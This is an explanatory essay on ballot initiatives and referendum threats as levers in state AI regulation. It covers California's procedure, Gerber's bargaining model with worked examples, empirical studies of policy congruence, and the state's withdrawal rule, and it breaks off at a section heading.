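# Ballot initiatives and referendum threats in AI governance

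## How initiatives and referendums work

A ballot initiative is a law or constitutional amendment that people propose by petition and voters then approve or reject. A veto referendum lets opponents of a law just passed by a legislature or city council gather signatures to put it to a vote, and the petition usually suspends the law until then. Both are forms of direct democracy. About half the American states and thousands of cities and counties allow one or both.

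Artificial intelligence reaches the ballot because states and local governments regulate many of its uses and the places where its infrastructure is built. States write rules on deepfakes and on chatbots for children, while cities and counties decide what surveillance software their police may buy and where data centers may be built. States have been quick to fill the gaps Congress has left. In California alone, Governor Gavin Newsom signed more than twenty AI-related bills in two years, according to *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to start legal challenges to state AI laws that he considers too burdensome, but the order suggests leaving lawful child-safety rules to the states. That made child safety a comparatively safe subject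 for a state campaign.

An initiative lets voters bypass a legislature that ignores them, but anyone who can pay for a petition can also use one, even to bypass a legislature that listens to voters. It is therefore unclear whether initiatives give more control over AI to the public or to the companies and wealthy campaigners who can afford them.

### The instruments

An initiative can propose a statute or an amendment to the state constitution. An amendment takes more signatures in most states that allow both, and it is harder to undo. In California, only another popular vote can change an amendment, but legislators can change a voter-approved statute if its text allows it. The Hoover Institution's *Why does California have ballot initiatives, and how do they work?* explains that sponsors who expect a hostile legislature therefore tend to write amendments.

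Most initiatives are direct, meaning that a proposal with enough signatures goes straight to the voters. An indirect initiative goes to the legislature first, and voters see it only if lawmakers decline to adopt it. In Ohio, sponsors of a statute need 124,046 signatures to place it before the legislature and the same number again to reach the ballot. California also had an indirect initiative until voters abolished it in 1966, but campaigners used it only four times. The legislature adopted one measure and voters defeated the other three, according to the American Association of University Women's *Study of California Initiatives* (2016).

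A veto referendum has a much shorter deadline than an initiative. In California, opponents of a new law have 90 days from its enactment to get an official title, print petitions and collect 546,651 valid signatures, according to the California Secretary of State, who runs the state's elections. A referendum cannot target urgency laws, laws that call elections, or tax levies and appropriations for ordinary state expenses. Voters choose between "Keep the law" and "Overturn the law".

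A legislature or council can also place a question on the ballot itself, through a legislative referral. Every state has some form of referral, and every state but Delaware requires a popular vote on constitutional amendments that the legislature proposes, according to the Initiative & Referendum Institute. In California, referring an amendment takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and no signature from the governor, while referring a statute takes a simple majority and the governor's signature. Referrals outnumber measures that come from citizens' petitions. *2026 ballot measures*, from the online encyclopedia Ballotpedia, gives an average of 161 statewide measures in each even-numbered year from 2010 to 2024, of which 108 were referrals, mostly by legislatures, and 53 came from petitions.

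An advisory question asks voters for their opinion, and the result is not binding. These questions are rare at the state level, with one to five in each of those election years.

### Where voters have these powers

States vary in which of these tools they offer. Ballotpedia's *States with initiative or referendum* lists 26 states, plus Washington, D.C. Of those states, 24 have some form of initiative, with 21 allowing initiatives for statutes and 18 for constitutional amendments. Florida and Illinois allow them only for constitutional amendments. Twenty-three states have the veto referendum, which is the only statewide tool citizens have in Maryland and New Mexico. Mississippi's initiative process remains in its constitution but can't be used, because it requires signatures from five congressional districts and the state has had four since 2001.

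Signature requirements also differ by state. An initiated statute needs 15,582 signatures to reach the ballot in North Dakota and 546,651 in California. New York, Texas and Virginia have no statewide initiative or veto referendum.

Some states without a statewide initiative process still let cities and counties hold initiatives, often because a city's charter provides for them. New York City and Los Angeles both have the initiative and the veto referendum. Local voters can therefore decide on a data center or a police camera contract even where voters cannot put AI policy on a statewide ballot.

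The United States has no national initiative or referendum process. According to New America's *A Case for Responsibly Expanding Citizen Led Policymaking in the United States*, Americans use direct democracy more than the people of almost any other country, yet the United States is among the very few advanced democracies that have never held a national referendum. Swiss citizens can propose constitutional amendments and force votes on new federal laws, but an American campaign for a national rule on AI has to go through Congress. Such a campaign can use petitions to change the law in a single state, which matters most in a state as large as California, where many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

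### One California initiative, from filing to vote

Californians adopted the initiative, the referendum and the recall of officials in 1911, in a revolt against the railroads' control of the legislature. The procedure has since grown more elaborate, as the process for putting a new statute on the November 3, 2026 ballot shows.

Anyone can propose a measure by filing its text with the attorney general and paying $2,000, which the state refunds if the measure qualifies. The attorney general then posts the text for 30 days of public comment, and the sponsors can amend it in response. State analysts estimate the measure's cost. This stage takes about 65 days and ends when the attorney general, who is an elected official, issues an official title and summary. The sponsors must print these on every petition, and they are the description of the law that most signers will read.

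The group then has 180 days to collect valid signatures from registered voters equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last governor's election for a statute, or 8 percent for a constitutional amendment. About 10.9 million people voted for governor in 2022, so the thresholds for 2026 were 546,651 and 874,641. Turnout was higher in 2018, at almost 12.5 million votes, which set the statute threshold at about 623,000. Sponsors of statutes in 2026 therefore needed some 12 percent fewer signatures than in 2022. Ballotpedia's *Signature requirements for ballot measures in California* puts the 2026 statute threshold at 2.5 percent of registered voters.

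Once the group has collected a quarter of the signatures it needs, it must tell the secretary of state, and committees of both houses must hold joint public hearings on the proposal. Legislators can criticize the measure at the hearings but cannot amend it or keep it off the ballot, as the California Association of Realtors' *Ballot Basics* notes.

The group hands its petitions to county officials, who count the signatures and check a random sample against the voter rolls. If the sample projects more than 110 percent of the required number of valid signatures, the petition succeeds. If it projects less than 95 percent, the petition fails. In between, the counties have to check every signature. Sponsors therefore collect far more signatures than they need. The campaign for a 2026 home-loan initiative submitted over 918,000, and Ballotpedia News reported that counties were finding 78.7 percent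 of them valid on average. At that rate, about 720,000 would be valid, above the roughly 601,000 needed to avoid a full check.

These steps must be finished 131 days before the election, which in 2026 meant June 25. The secretary of state suggested submitting petitions by April 17 to leave time for a random-sample check of signatures, and by January 12 for a full check. To meet the April date and use the full 180 days for gathering signatures, a group had to file by about mid-August 2025, nearly fifteen months before the vote. Sponsors may withdraw a measure until the 131-day deadline, which lets them bargain with legislators. After that, the measure goes to the voters. On June 25 the California Secretary of State (2026) certified nine initiatives for the November ballot, alongside five legislative referrals.

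The campaign runs through the summer and fall. The state mails every voting household a guide with the attorney general's summary, an analysis by the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal office, and arguments from both sides. Any other outreach to voters depends on what the campaigns can raise. In 2026 they spent a total of nearly $1 billion on the 14 measures, a record for state ballot measures (Echelman, 2026, *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*).

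Voters then approve or reject the text as the sponsors wrote it, and neither they nor a legislative committee can amend it. A measure passes with a simple majority of the votes cast on it, and an approved statute normally takes effect on the fifth day after the secretary of state files the official result.

### When rival measures both pass

Two groups can put competing laws on the same ballot, and voters can approve both. Under the *California Constitution* (Justia's online copy), if provisions of the two conflict, those of the measure with more yes votes prevail, even if it passed by a smaller percentage. Suppose 11 million people vote on measure A and 55 percent approve it, while 12 million vote on measure B and 52 percent approve it. A has 6.05 million yes votes and B has 6.24 million, so B's provisions prevail where the two conflict.

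How much of the losing measure survives depends on the kind of conflict. Courts first try to reconcile laws on the same subject, as Justice David Eagleson wrote for the California Supreme Court in 1990. But the court held in that case that when two initiatives each set up a comprehensive scheme for the same subject, only the one with more votes takes effect.

This gives opponents who cannot persuade a majority to vote no another way to beat an initiative: they can write a milder or contrary measure and try to win more yes votes for it. On California's 2026 ballot, Proposition 40 would have put a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of billionaires, and Propositions 41 and 42 would each have barred taxes designed in that way. The California Secretary of State's voter guide for Proposition 40, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, warned that either rival could stop the tax from becoming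 law even if most voters approved it. Proposition 42 also included a clause voiding any conflicting measure that received fewer yes votes. Voters defeated the tax, as Kaplow (2026) reported in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*, so the courts did not have to resolve the conflict.

### The odds and the price

Most initiatives fail before they reach a vote. Klaus and colleagues count 2,152 that sponsors had submitted for a title and summary since the process began, of which 19 percent gathered enough signatures. Of the 401 that went to a vote, 35 percent passed, so about one in fifteen of the proposals submitted became law.

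The long-run average flatters recent campaigns. In 1914, 12 of 21 titled initiatives gathered enough signatures, according to the California Secretary of State's *Initiative Totals by Summary Year*. By contrast, Ballotpedia's *California 2026 ballot propositions* shows sponsors filing 617 initiatives for the elections from 2010 to 2024, of which the state certified 70, or about one in nine. (Ballotpedia counts filings and not titles, so the two series do not match exactly.)

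Neither figure is a good guide to a well-funded campaign's chances, because the pool includes every proposal that somebody paid $2,000 to file, among them a 2026 plan for a vote on California's independence. Volunteers almost never collect enough signatures in 180 days, so serious sponsors hire firms that charge by the signature, at rates that rise as the deadline approaches. The Hoover Institution puts the usual cost of qualifying at several million dollars, not including advertising. A sponsor with that money is nearly assured of a place on the ballot, while 19 percent probably overstates the chances of a sponsor without it.

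Money has less influence on the vote itself. Klaus and colleagues, one of whom has polled Californians for decades, observe that unsure voters default to no, which preserves the status quo. This hurts an initiative's sponsor but may help opponents of a new law, since a suspended law is not yet part of the status quo. The secretary of state's list of veto referendums is consistent with this, as Californians rejected 29 of the 50 challenged laws they voted on between 1912 and 2016. The evidence is thin, though, because opponents presumably challenge the laws they think they can beat.

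Campaigners filed at least six initiatives on AI in California for the 2026 election. They ranged from limits on children's use of chatbots to a state commission that would license AI companies to build more capable systems. None of the six reached the ballot.

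## Why a threat can change a law without a vote, and what the studies find

An initiative can change a law without reaching the ballot. If legislators think a sponsor could qualify a measure and win, they may pass enough of what the sponsor wants that the campaign is no longer worth running. This indirect effect may help explain why sponsors keep filing initiatives in California even though so few become law.

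Anyone who counts only the measures that pass will miss such effects and misjudge how much power the process gives to those who can use it. But a law that legislators pass under threat looks much like one they would have passed anyway, so researchers have had to look for these effects indirectly.

### The bargaining model

The standard account comes from the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber, whose *Legislative Response to the Threat of Popular Initiatives* (1996) adapted Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's 1978 model. In that model, an agenda setter can put a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the voters, who compare it with what they will get if they reject it. When that fallback is bad enough, the setter can win approval for something quite far from what voters like best.

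In the simple version of Gerber's model, published in *Citizens as Legislators* (1998), the legislature moves first and either passes a law or leaves the existing one in place. That policy stands if no initiative passes. The sponsor, as agenda setter, then decides whether to pay for an initiative and what to put in it. If there is an initiative, the median voter picks whichever of the two policies is closer to their own ideal. This voter has half the electorate on each side, so their choice decides a majority vote on a single scale. Everyone knows what everyone else wants, so the legislature can predict the sponsor's response before it acts.

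A ballot threat matters only when legislators and voters want different things, which can happen even though legislators are elected. The economist John Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators mostly vote according to their own ideology, whatever their constituents prefer on the bill at hand. Districts usually elect someone who shares their general outlook, but they can still disagree with that person on many individual issues.

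### A worked example

Suppose a state is deciding how strictly to regulate chatbots for children, on a scale from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (strict). The legislature wants 3, the median voter wants 7 and the sponsor wants 9. All three dislike a law that is too strict as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. The sponsor would accept a law up to 3 points further from its ideal to avoid paying for a campaign. For now, assume that any measure the median voter prefers to the existing law is certain to win.

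If the legislature passes a law at 3, the sponsor can propose a measure at 9. The median voter is 4 points from the law and only 2 from the measure, so the measure wins. The sponsor gains 6 points at a cost of 3, and the legislature ends up 6 points from what it wanted. The legislature would do better to concede something in advance.

If the legislature's law is x, the median voter will accept a measure above 7 as long as it is closer to 7 than x is, so the strictest measure that can win is 14 − x. Against a law of 5, that limit is 9, so the sponsor can still get its ideal and gain 4 points, more than the campaign costs. Above 5, the limit starts to bind, and the sponsor's gain is (14 − x) − x, or 14 − 2x. When x is 5.5, the strictest measure that can win is 8.5, and the sponsor would gain 3 points, exactly what the campaign costs. Assuming an indifferent sponsor does not run a campaign,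 the legislature passes 5.5. Gerber's general rule for this arrangement of preferences gives the same answer. When the cost is fairly low, the law ends up half the cost of a campaign away from the median voter.

If the cost rises to 7, an initiative is no longer worthwhile for the sponsor, who can gain at most 6 points over a law of 3, by winning with 9. The legislature therefore keeps 3 and can ignore the sponsor.

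Uncertainty about the vote weakens the sponsor's threat just as a higher campaign cost does, and an even chance of winning has the same effect as doubling the cost. Suppose a campaign again costs 3, but the sponsor has only an even chance of winning with any measure that the median voter would otherwise prefer. Against a law of 3, its expected gain is half of 6, which is 3. The sponsor pays 3 for the campaign whether it wins or loses, so it again has nothing to gain, and the legislature keeps the law at 3.

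| Cost of a campaign | Chance of winning | Law that the legislature passes | Best measure the sponsor could run against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | certain | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | three in four | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | six in ten | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | one in two | 3 | 9 |
| 7 | certain | 3 | 9 |

If campaigns are free, the legislature has to pass exactly what the median voter wants. As the sponsor's chance of winning falls, the law moves back toward the legislature's ideal, and most of that change happens as the chance drops from 75% to 50%. So a legislator who is fairly sure that a measure would pass should act very differently from one who thinks it's a toss-up.

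The sponsor must also want to move the law in the same direction as the median voter, because under these assumptions a threat can only pull the law toward that voter. Suppose that a company wants a law of 1, the legislature wants 3 and voters want 7. Any measure below 3 is further from the voters than the law they already have, so the company has no threat to make. Companies can use a threat when legislators want stricter rules than voters do. If the legislature wants 8, the median voter 5 and the company 1, a cost of 3 forces the law down to 6.5.

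### What makes a threat credible

A threat to propose a ballot measure is credible if the sponsor can pay for the measure, could win the vote, and would gain more than the measure costs. As Gerber summarizes it, legislators can ignore a group that cannot pass its measure directly.

That takes money, but how easily the sponsor can raise it matters more than the amount. Gerber reports that the sponsors of five major California initiatives spent an average of over $7 million on each in 1994. That sum might be a 7 on the scale above for a small advocacy group and close to 0 for a large company. She concludes that indirect influence mostly gives already powerful groups another way to get what they want, and does little for those who lack influence elsewhere. I think the model supports this conclusion, but voters can still benefit, because a rich sponsor has to aim for something that the median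 voter prefers.

Legislators can also change the cost of a campaign. Another paper by Matsusaka (2025) tracks seventy years of changes to initiative and referendum rights, and notes that some legislators have proposed making the process harder to use after voters legalized marijuana, raised minimum wages and expanded Medicaid. In the example, a legislature that raised the cost of a campaign from 3 to 6 would get its ideal law back without persuading anyone.

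Legislators must also believe the measure is popular. Gerber's example of overwhelming support is California's "three strikes" measure, which required life sentences for people convicted of three felonies. It qualified for the ballot mostly through volunteers, and an early poll found 84 percent in favor. Legislators passed an identical law before the vote. The sponsors left their measure on the ballot anyway, and it won 72 percent of the vote in November 1994.

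A near deadline helps the sponsor because by then it has already spent much of the money. Sponsors who want legislators to take them seriously draft a text, commission polls, hire a consulting firm and start gathering signatures, and as Gerber points out, the rest may then cost fairly little. If qualifying used up 2 of the 3 points, only 1 remains, so a sponsor who expects to win will hold out for a law within 1 point of its measure. In California the pressure peaks at the withdrawal deadline, because after that the sponsor can no longer offer to withdraw its measure in exchange for a law.

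But the text is fixed by then. If the measure stands at 8.5, legislators who still have time can pass 6, and the median voter, at 7, will prefer their law (1 point away) to the measure (1.5 points away). Hug (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Initiatives*, models something close to this. Under the direct initiative, the legislature has to guess what a sponsor might propose, but under the indirect initiative it can respond to an actual proposal. Hug finds that voters' preferences are likely to have less influence under the indirect initiative, though he calls his evidence from the states suggestive.

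Finally, the sponsor has to prefer the measure to the deal. A sponsor who wants 5 gains only 2 points by replacing a law of 3, which doesn't cover a cost of 3, so legislators can safely refuse to negotiate. They can't safely refuse the sponsor who wants 9. The people best placed to threaten are therefore often those who want considerably more than most voters do, even though the law they extract is a compromise.

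### When voters change their minds

Campaigns try to move the median voter's position, which the argument so far has treated as fixed. *Guns in the Ballot Box* (Joslyn and Haider-Markel, 2000) tracked opinion on a gun-safety initiative in Washington State, along with newspaper coverage and both sides' spending. In the final weeks, support dropped appreciably as the information reaching voters shifted. The most politically aware respondents changed their views the most. The study covers only one campaign, and the timing can't prove that the new information caused the drop. Still, legislators who have seen support fall this way will give less weight to an early poll.

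In the example, suppose legislators expect the opposing campaign to pull the median voter from 7 down to 6. The law needed to deter the sponsor then falls from 5.5 to 4.5. If they expect the median voter to fall to 4.5, the strictest measure that could beat a law of 3 is 6. The sponsor would gain only 3, so the threat disappears. Voters would still want stricter rules than the legislature does, but the difference would be too small to make a campaign worthwhile for the sponsor.

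If the median voter moves down to 2, the sponsor at 9 has no winning measure, while a company that wants 0 now has one. With a campaign cost of 1, the company can force the law from 3 down to 2.5. So an industry that can credibly promise an expensive and effective campaign may weaken someone else's threat before anyone has gathered a signature, and if the campaign would move the median voter far enough, the industry gains a threat of its own.

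### When legislators misjudge voters

The conclusion that threats only move laws toward the median voter depends on everyone knowing what that voter wants. When Matsusaka and McCarty dropped that assumption in *Political Resource Allocation* (2001), they found that initiatives always help the voter if representatives are faithful to the voter's wishes, but can lead representatives who pursue their own agenda to choose policies further from what the voter wants.

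For example, on the same scale, the legislature wants 3, the sponsor wants 9, and a campaign costs 2. The median voter wants 3.5, but the legislators and the sponsor don't know this and think there's an even chance that the median voter wants 8.

If the legislature passes 3, its ideal, the sponsor will run a measure at 9, because the expected gain is half of 6 points, or 3, which is more than the campaign costs. The legislature would then have an even chance of ending up with a law 6 points from its ideal. It passes 5 instead, which is only 2 points from its ideal and reduces the sponsor's expected gain to 2, no more than the cost of the campaign. The voter ends up with a law 1.5 points from their ideal instead of half a point. If everyone had known the voter's ideal, the sponsor could have won at most a measure at 4, which wouldn't have been worth the money.

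Hug suggests that governments know least about voters' preferences on new issues, or where preferences have recently changed. AI regulation fits both descriptions, so legislators who face an AI initiative may well concede too much or too little.

Voters may not judge measures by distance alone. *The Common Good and Voter Polarization* (Kendall and Matsusaka, 2025) estimated a model of voting on California propositions from 1986 to 2020, in which voters can care both about how close a measure is to their own position and about whether it is good for everyone. It found that 74 percent of voters put significant weight on the common good. A measure that people see as good for everyone could therefore win even when it is further from voters' positions than a model based on distance alone allows, and one that looks self-serving could lose even when it is close. I don't think this undermines the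 bargaining argument, because legislators can still estimate a measure's chances, but it makes the comparison of 8.5 with 5.5 a rough guide at best.

### Testing the model on one law

Gerber tested the model on laws that require a parent's consent before a teenager can have an abortion. She used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a state having such a law varied with several factors, including public opinion in the state, whether it had the initiative, and other differences between states. Laws passed by legislatures in initiative states reflected the median voter's preference more closely than laws passed in other states.

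According to Wikisum's *Gerber*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, Gerber's opinion data came from surveys around the 1988, 1990 and 1992 Senate elections, with 55 to 107 respondents per state and an average of 83. States that required more signatures were less likely to have a consent law, according to the notes, which fits the model because a higher requirement raises the sponsor's cost.

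This is decent support for the theory on a single issue, but an estimate from 83 people can easily be off by ten points. Abortion is also an unusual subject. Organized groups on both sides were plainly ready to pay for a campaign, so credible threats were more likely than on most issues.

### A null result and a quarrel over method

In the same year, Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin published *Gun Behind the Door?*, which looked at policy in general and found no effect from initiatives. As Wikisum summarizes it, they gave each state one score for how liberal or conservative its public was and another for its policies, and the two were no more closely linked in initiative states than elsewhere. They also pointed out that voters outside California and Oregon rarely see initiatives, and that many of those they do see fail, so it isn't obvious why legislators should worry about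 them.

Matsusaka objected in 2001 that a test of this kind can't answer the question, because the regression shows how much policy moves when opinion moves, but not whether policy is where voters want it. Suppose voters in five states want laws at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on some policy scale. One set of legislatures passes laws at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which track opinion perfectly but are always 4 points too low. Another set passes laws at 6 everywhere, which ignore opinion but miss by only 1.2 points on average. A researcher who compares slopes will call the first set more responsive, even though its laws are much further from what voters want.

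Hagen, Lascher and John Camobreco replied that it is legitimate to ask whether opinion predicts policy better in initiative states. They added that surveys about specific policies exist only for prominent subjects such as the death penalty, so for questions such as the exact level of school spending, a general ideology score is the best measure available. The second point seems right to me, but a lack of better data doesn't answer the objection that the slopes can't show how close policy is to what voters want.

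The same objection applies to Gerber's result to the extent that it also rests on a stronger link between opinion and law in initiative states, and Matsusaka makes this criticism of the estimates in Gerber's 1999 book. Studies that measure the strength of this link, including those that find no effect, can't settle much about whether voters get what they want.

### Counting how often voters get their way

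Matsusaka (2010), in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, tried to get around the problem by choosing issues with only two possible outcomes. A state either has the death penalty or it doesn't, so a researcher can use a survey to find which outcome the majority prefers and then check whether the state's policy matches. Matsusaka calls a match "congruence". He took ten issues from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and checked all 50 states on each one. The issues included same-sex marriage, term limits, the estate tax and several abortion questions.

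Of the 500 combinations, 59 percent were congruent, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips. The figure was 58 percent when counting only the opinions of people who voted, and 60 percent when counting only strongly held opinions. Congruence ranged from 88 percent on same-sex marriage to 32 percent on term limits for legislators. Matsusaka notes that these were controversial questions and that states surely follow the majority on many dull ones. Still, the results suggest that legislatures and voters often disagree, which leaves room for a threat to change the law.

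The raw rate was 64 percent in states with the initiative and 54 percent in states without it. Once Matsusaka controlled for the size of the majority, population, education, region, the age of the state and whether judges face re-election, the difference grew to 18 or 19 percentage points.

The opinion figures are unreliable for some states because most of the surveys were designed to represent the nation as a whole. For about a third of the observations, Matsusaka had too few respondents and had to estimate opinion from the state's general ideology. But the measure depends only on which side had the majority, and on seven of the ten issues that was the same side in every state, so even a bad estimate would usually pick the right side. Excluding the estimated cases lowered the overall rate only slightly, to 57 percent.

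I'm more concerned about the choice of issues. Most were social questions, and the majority took the conservative side in 86 percent of cases, so anything that made initiative states more conservative would also have made them look more democratic. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips counted matches in much the same way, using national surveys to estimate each state's opinion. They put congruence at 48 percent and could not confirm that initiatives improve it. Matsusaka's argument about slopes doesn't apply to their result, because they weren't comparing slopes.

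### Separating threats from votes

A gap between initiative states and other states could come from measures that voters passed (the direct effect), from threats (the indirect effect), or from both. Matsusaka (2012), in *Disentangling the Direct and Indirect Effects of the Initiative Process*, tried to separate the two effects using nine of the ten issues. States that approved an initiative on an issue show both effects. States that allow initiatives but never approved one on that issue should show only the indirect effect. Both groups are compared with states that don't have the initiative.

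| | Share of policies that match majority opinion |
|---|---|
| States without the initiative | 46.9% |
| Initiative states, no measure approved on the issue | 56.1% |
| Initiative states, measure approved on the issue | 78.0% |

With controls, having the initiative available raised the chance of a match by 9 percentage points, and approving a measure raised it by another 26. Matsusaka concludes that threats have a real but secondary effect, and that models in which initiatives work only through threats leave out most of the effect of initiatives.

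That description is fair for issues where voters pass a measure, but it is less clearly right for the process as a whole, because voters had approved a measure in only about 24 percent of the cases in initiative states. The extra 26 points in those cases add about 6 points to the average, while the 9 points apply to all the cases in those states. By Matsusaka's numbers, the availability of the initiative therefore accounts for more than half of the total difference of 16 points.

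Neither estimate is very reliable. Matsusaka reports both as significant at the 10 percent level or better, a lenient standard, and the difference between them falls just short of it. The estimate of the direct effect depends heavily on term limits, which reached the ballot in 21 states. Without that issue, it is larger but too noisy to distinguish from zero. Term limits are also unusual because they threaten legislators' own jobs, so legislators might rather let voters impose them than vote for them, however credible the threat.

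The same paper looks at what happens when a measure loses. Gerber had suggested that even a failed initiative can help its sponsor by showing legislators that the group cares and can spend. Her example is a pair of 1996 California measures to regulate health maintenance organizations. Both lost, yet in the next three months legislators introduced at least 27 bills on the subject, compared with one in the year before the election. (None had passed both houses when she wrote.)

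Matsusaka's figures suggest the opposite. When voters rejected a conservative initiative, the state was 21 percentage points more likely to have the liberal policy than a state without initiatives, and the reverse held for liberal measures. He infers that legislators treat a defeat as evidence of what voters want. The finding is tentative because only 5 percent of his cases involved a failed measure, but it gives sponsors with weak support a good reason to settle before the vote. Legislators who know this can bargain harder with them.

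### Swiss cantons

The best evidence that threats matter more when voters and politicians disagree more comes from Switzerland. All 26 cantons allow initiatives and referendums, but some make them much easier to use than others. *The Democratic Effect of Direct Democracy* (Leemann and Wasserfallen, 2016) covers ten policies that a canton either has or lacks, such as smoking bans and voting rights for foreigners. Leemann and Wasserfallen asked 1,507 voters and 431 cantonal politicians about all ten, to measure what voters and the government wanted on the same scale.

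A national sample of 1,507 includes very few people from a small canton, so the study sorted voters into 192 types by sex, age, education and kind of residence. It estimated each type's support for each policy in each canton, using data from similar people elsewhere, and then weighted the types by their numbers in the canton's census. For politicians, it used a similar method by party, weighting each party by its share of the cantonal government.

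Their theory differs a little from Gerber's. A law is either in force or not, and the government has only a rough idea of what voters think. Voters act only if they care enough to justify the cost of a challenge. If that cost is 0.35 on a scale where full support is 1, they will challenge a new law only when support for it is below 32.5 percent. A government can therefore pass a law that a narrow majority dislikes, but a large majority will stop it.

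The results are consistent with this. When the government and voters were on the same side, cantons with limited and extensive direct democracy did not clearly differ in how likely policy was to match the majority (the difference was about 17 points, with a margin of error that reaches zero). When they were on opposite sides and 10 points apart, for example with 55 percent support in government and 45 percent among voters, policy was 41 points more likely to match the majority in cantons with extensive direct democracy. Matsusaka found a similar pattern in the United States. Where at least 80 percent of the public was on one side, 82 percent of initiative states had the majority's policy, compared with 46 percent of other states.

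Leemann and Wasserfallen also checked whether a canton had held a vote on the policy in the previous three years, and found that this made no difference. They take this as evidence that the effect is mostly indirect, with governments giving way in advance. I put less weight on this evidence. Their variable records any recent vote, including those in which voters rejected a change, while Matsusaka's direct effect comes from measures that voters approved at any time up to 2006, so the two findings don't really conflict.

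Cantons with responsive politics may have chosen to have more direct democracy, rather than becoming responsive because of it. To test this, the researchers used each canton's rules at the end of the 19th century to predict its present rules, then used only the predicted part in their analysis. The results held up, and today's policies can't have influenced rules from that time. The method assumes that the old rules affect today's policies only through today's rules. The researchers couldn't think of another route, but a long habit of frequent voting might have made a canton's politicians more attentive regardless of its current rules.

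These findings may apply less to California or Ohio, for two reasons. Leemann and Wasserfallen note that well-funded interest groups hardly exist in the small cantons, so voters and sponsors there are nearly the same people. They also expect weaker effects in the United States, where most issues line up along a single left-right divide that ordinary elections already handle. If so, an initiative would have the most effect on questions that cut across party lines.

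### What comparisons between states can't show

Swiss cantons at least resemble each other in many ways. American states with the initiative are mostly in the West, and their reasons for adopting it may also have shaped their policies. Earlier work by Matsusaka had found that initiative states spend less. *Fiscal Effects of the Voter Initiative Reconsidered* (Marschall and Ruhil, 2005) used data from 1960 to 2000 and a method that accounts for why states adopt the initiative, and found that the initiative raises both revenue and spending. Matsusaka tested whether his 2010 result was really an effect of being in the West and found that it wasn't, but controls can't rule out every difference of this kind.

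The 9-point effect of availability is especially prone to this problem because it is whatever difference remains between initiative states and other states after the controls. It may also include effects unrelated to bargaining. *Direct Democracy and Political Extremism*, a 2025 paper, finds that ideologically extreme candidates for state legislatures get significantly less support in initiative states than elsewhere. The proposed reason is that voters who can settle a heated issue directly don't need to elect an extremist to get their way on it. If that's right, legislatures in initiative states may already be closer to the median voter before anyone threatens an initiative.

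The hardest problem in studying these threats is that a perfectly successful one leaves no trace. In Gerber's model with full information, legislators foresee everything and the sponsor never has to file a petition. Even visible evidence is ambiguous. In 1993 California's legislature passed reforms to the state's environmental review law after many earlier attempts had failed. A coalition called Citizens Against Red Tape had lobbied for the reforms and hired a public relations company specializing in ballot campaigns. Environmentalists took this as a sign that an initiative was coming, but the coalition denied having considered one. Gerber concludes that nobody can know whether the threat, if there was one, produced the law.

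Each measure that reaches the ballot is a case in which bargaining failed or never happened. Robinson (2021), in *Direct democracy in representative systems*, asks why there are so many. In 2020 voters approved 29 of 39 initiatives, and 22 of those got more than 55 percent, so legislators could hardly have doubted what the public wanted.

Robinson first tested whether legislators were following their own districts. A policy can have a statewide majority and still be unpopular in most districts, if its supporters are concentrated in a few. But almost all the successful measures had majorities in most districts. He then compared the donors behind 77 successful initiative campaigns with the donors behind 13,500 legislators, and found that the initiative donors were more ideologically extreme. Votes on the measures also followed party lines only loosely. His explanation is that legislators neglect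 ideas from outside the parties, donors and groups they normally deal with, even when those ideas are popular.

This is a problem for the bargaining model, in which a popular, well-funded measure should never need a vote. It also suggests that threats may fail when legislators don't know the sponsor or neither party supports the cause. The sponsor may then have to spend the money and win before legislators take the measure seriously. Robinson can't say how often threats succeed without a vote, because nobody has a list of the initiatives that sponsors never filed after legislators gave them what they wanted.

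## California's withdrawal rule and the making of its privacy law

Some bargains over ballot measures leave a record. Since 2014, California has let sponsors withdraw a measure after collecting enough signatures to qualify it, usually in return for a law. One such trade produced the state's privacy law in 2018. In 2020, the same sponsor returned with another initiative, which required the state to write rules on automated decisions about Californians.

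### How the 2014 law works

Under the old law, sponsors could withdraw an initiative only until they handed their petitions to county officials. After that, it went to the voters even if legislators had passed everything the sponsors wanted. Darrell Steinberg, who led the state Senate in 2014, recalls in KQED's *The New Normal in California's Direct Democracy Process* that "it was all or nothing". His bill, SB 1253, let sponsors withdraw an initiative until 131 days before the election.

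California gives sponsors time to withdraw a measure by delaying when it legally qualifies. Under the act, as published in LegiScan's *Initiative measures* (2014), the secretary of state doesn't certify a measure with enough valid signatures until the 131st day before the election, and its sponsors can withdraw it until then. Every petition must carry a notice of this right. The act also makes it a crime for a sponsor to accept money or anything else of value for withdrawing a petition after filing it. So a company can't legally pay a sponsor to withdraw, but legislators can pass a law that the sponsor values more than any payment.

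A withdrawal needs the signature of every official sponsor, as Micheli explains in *California Legislature can negotiate measures off the ballot*. No one else has to sign, so the hundreds of thousands of people who signed the petition have no say if the sponsors settle the matter with legislators.

The withdrawal rule made petitions far more useful for bargaining. Sponsors used to negotiate before filing, when legislators could still doubt that the sponsors had enough signatures. Now they can negotiate after the signatures have been paid for and verified. In *The Ballot Initiative Transparency Act* (Romero and Puza, 2018), a legislative source says that sponsors bargain harder the more they have spent.

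Sponsors also have a reason to make a deal because the text is fixed. A staff member in the same study described a group that discovers a fatal error after six months of gathering signatures and can't correct it. At that point, both the sponsor and its opponents can get a better text only through a bill, which legislators must pass and the governor must sign before certification.

Ballotpedia's *States where qualified ballot initiatives can be withdrawn* lists only three other states: Colorado, Idaho and Nevada. In Nevada, a teachers' union agreed in 2021 to drop two tax initiatives after a deal with legislators, but the secretary of state argued that the constitution gave her no power to remove them. The state's supreme court sided with the union in 2022.

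### How often sponsors settle

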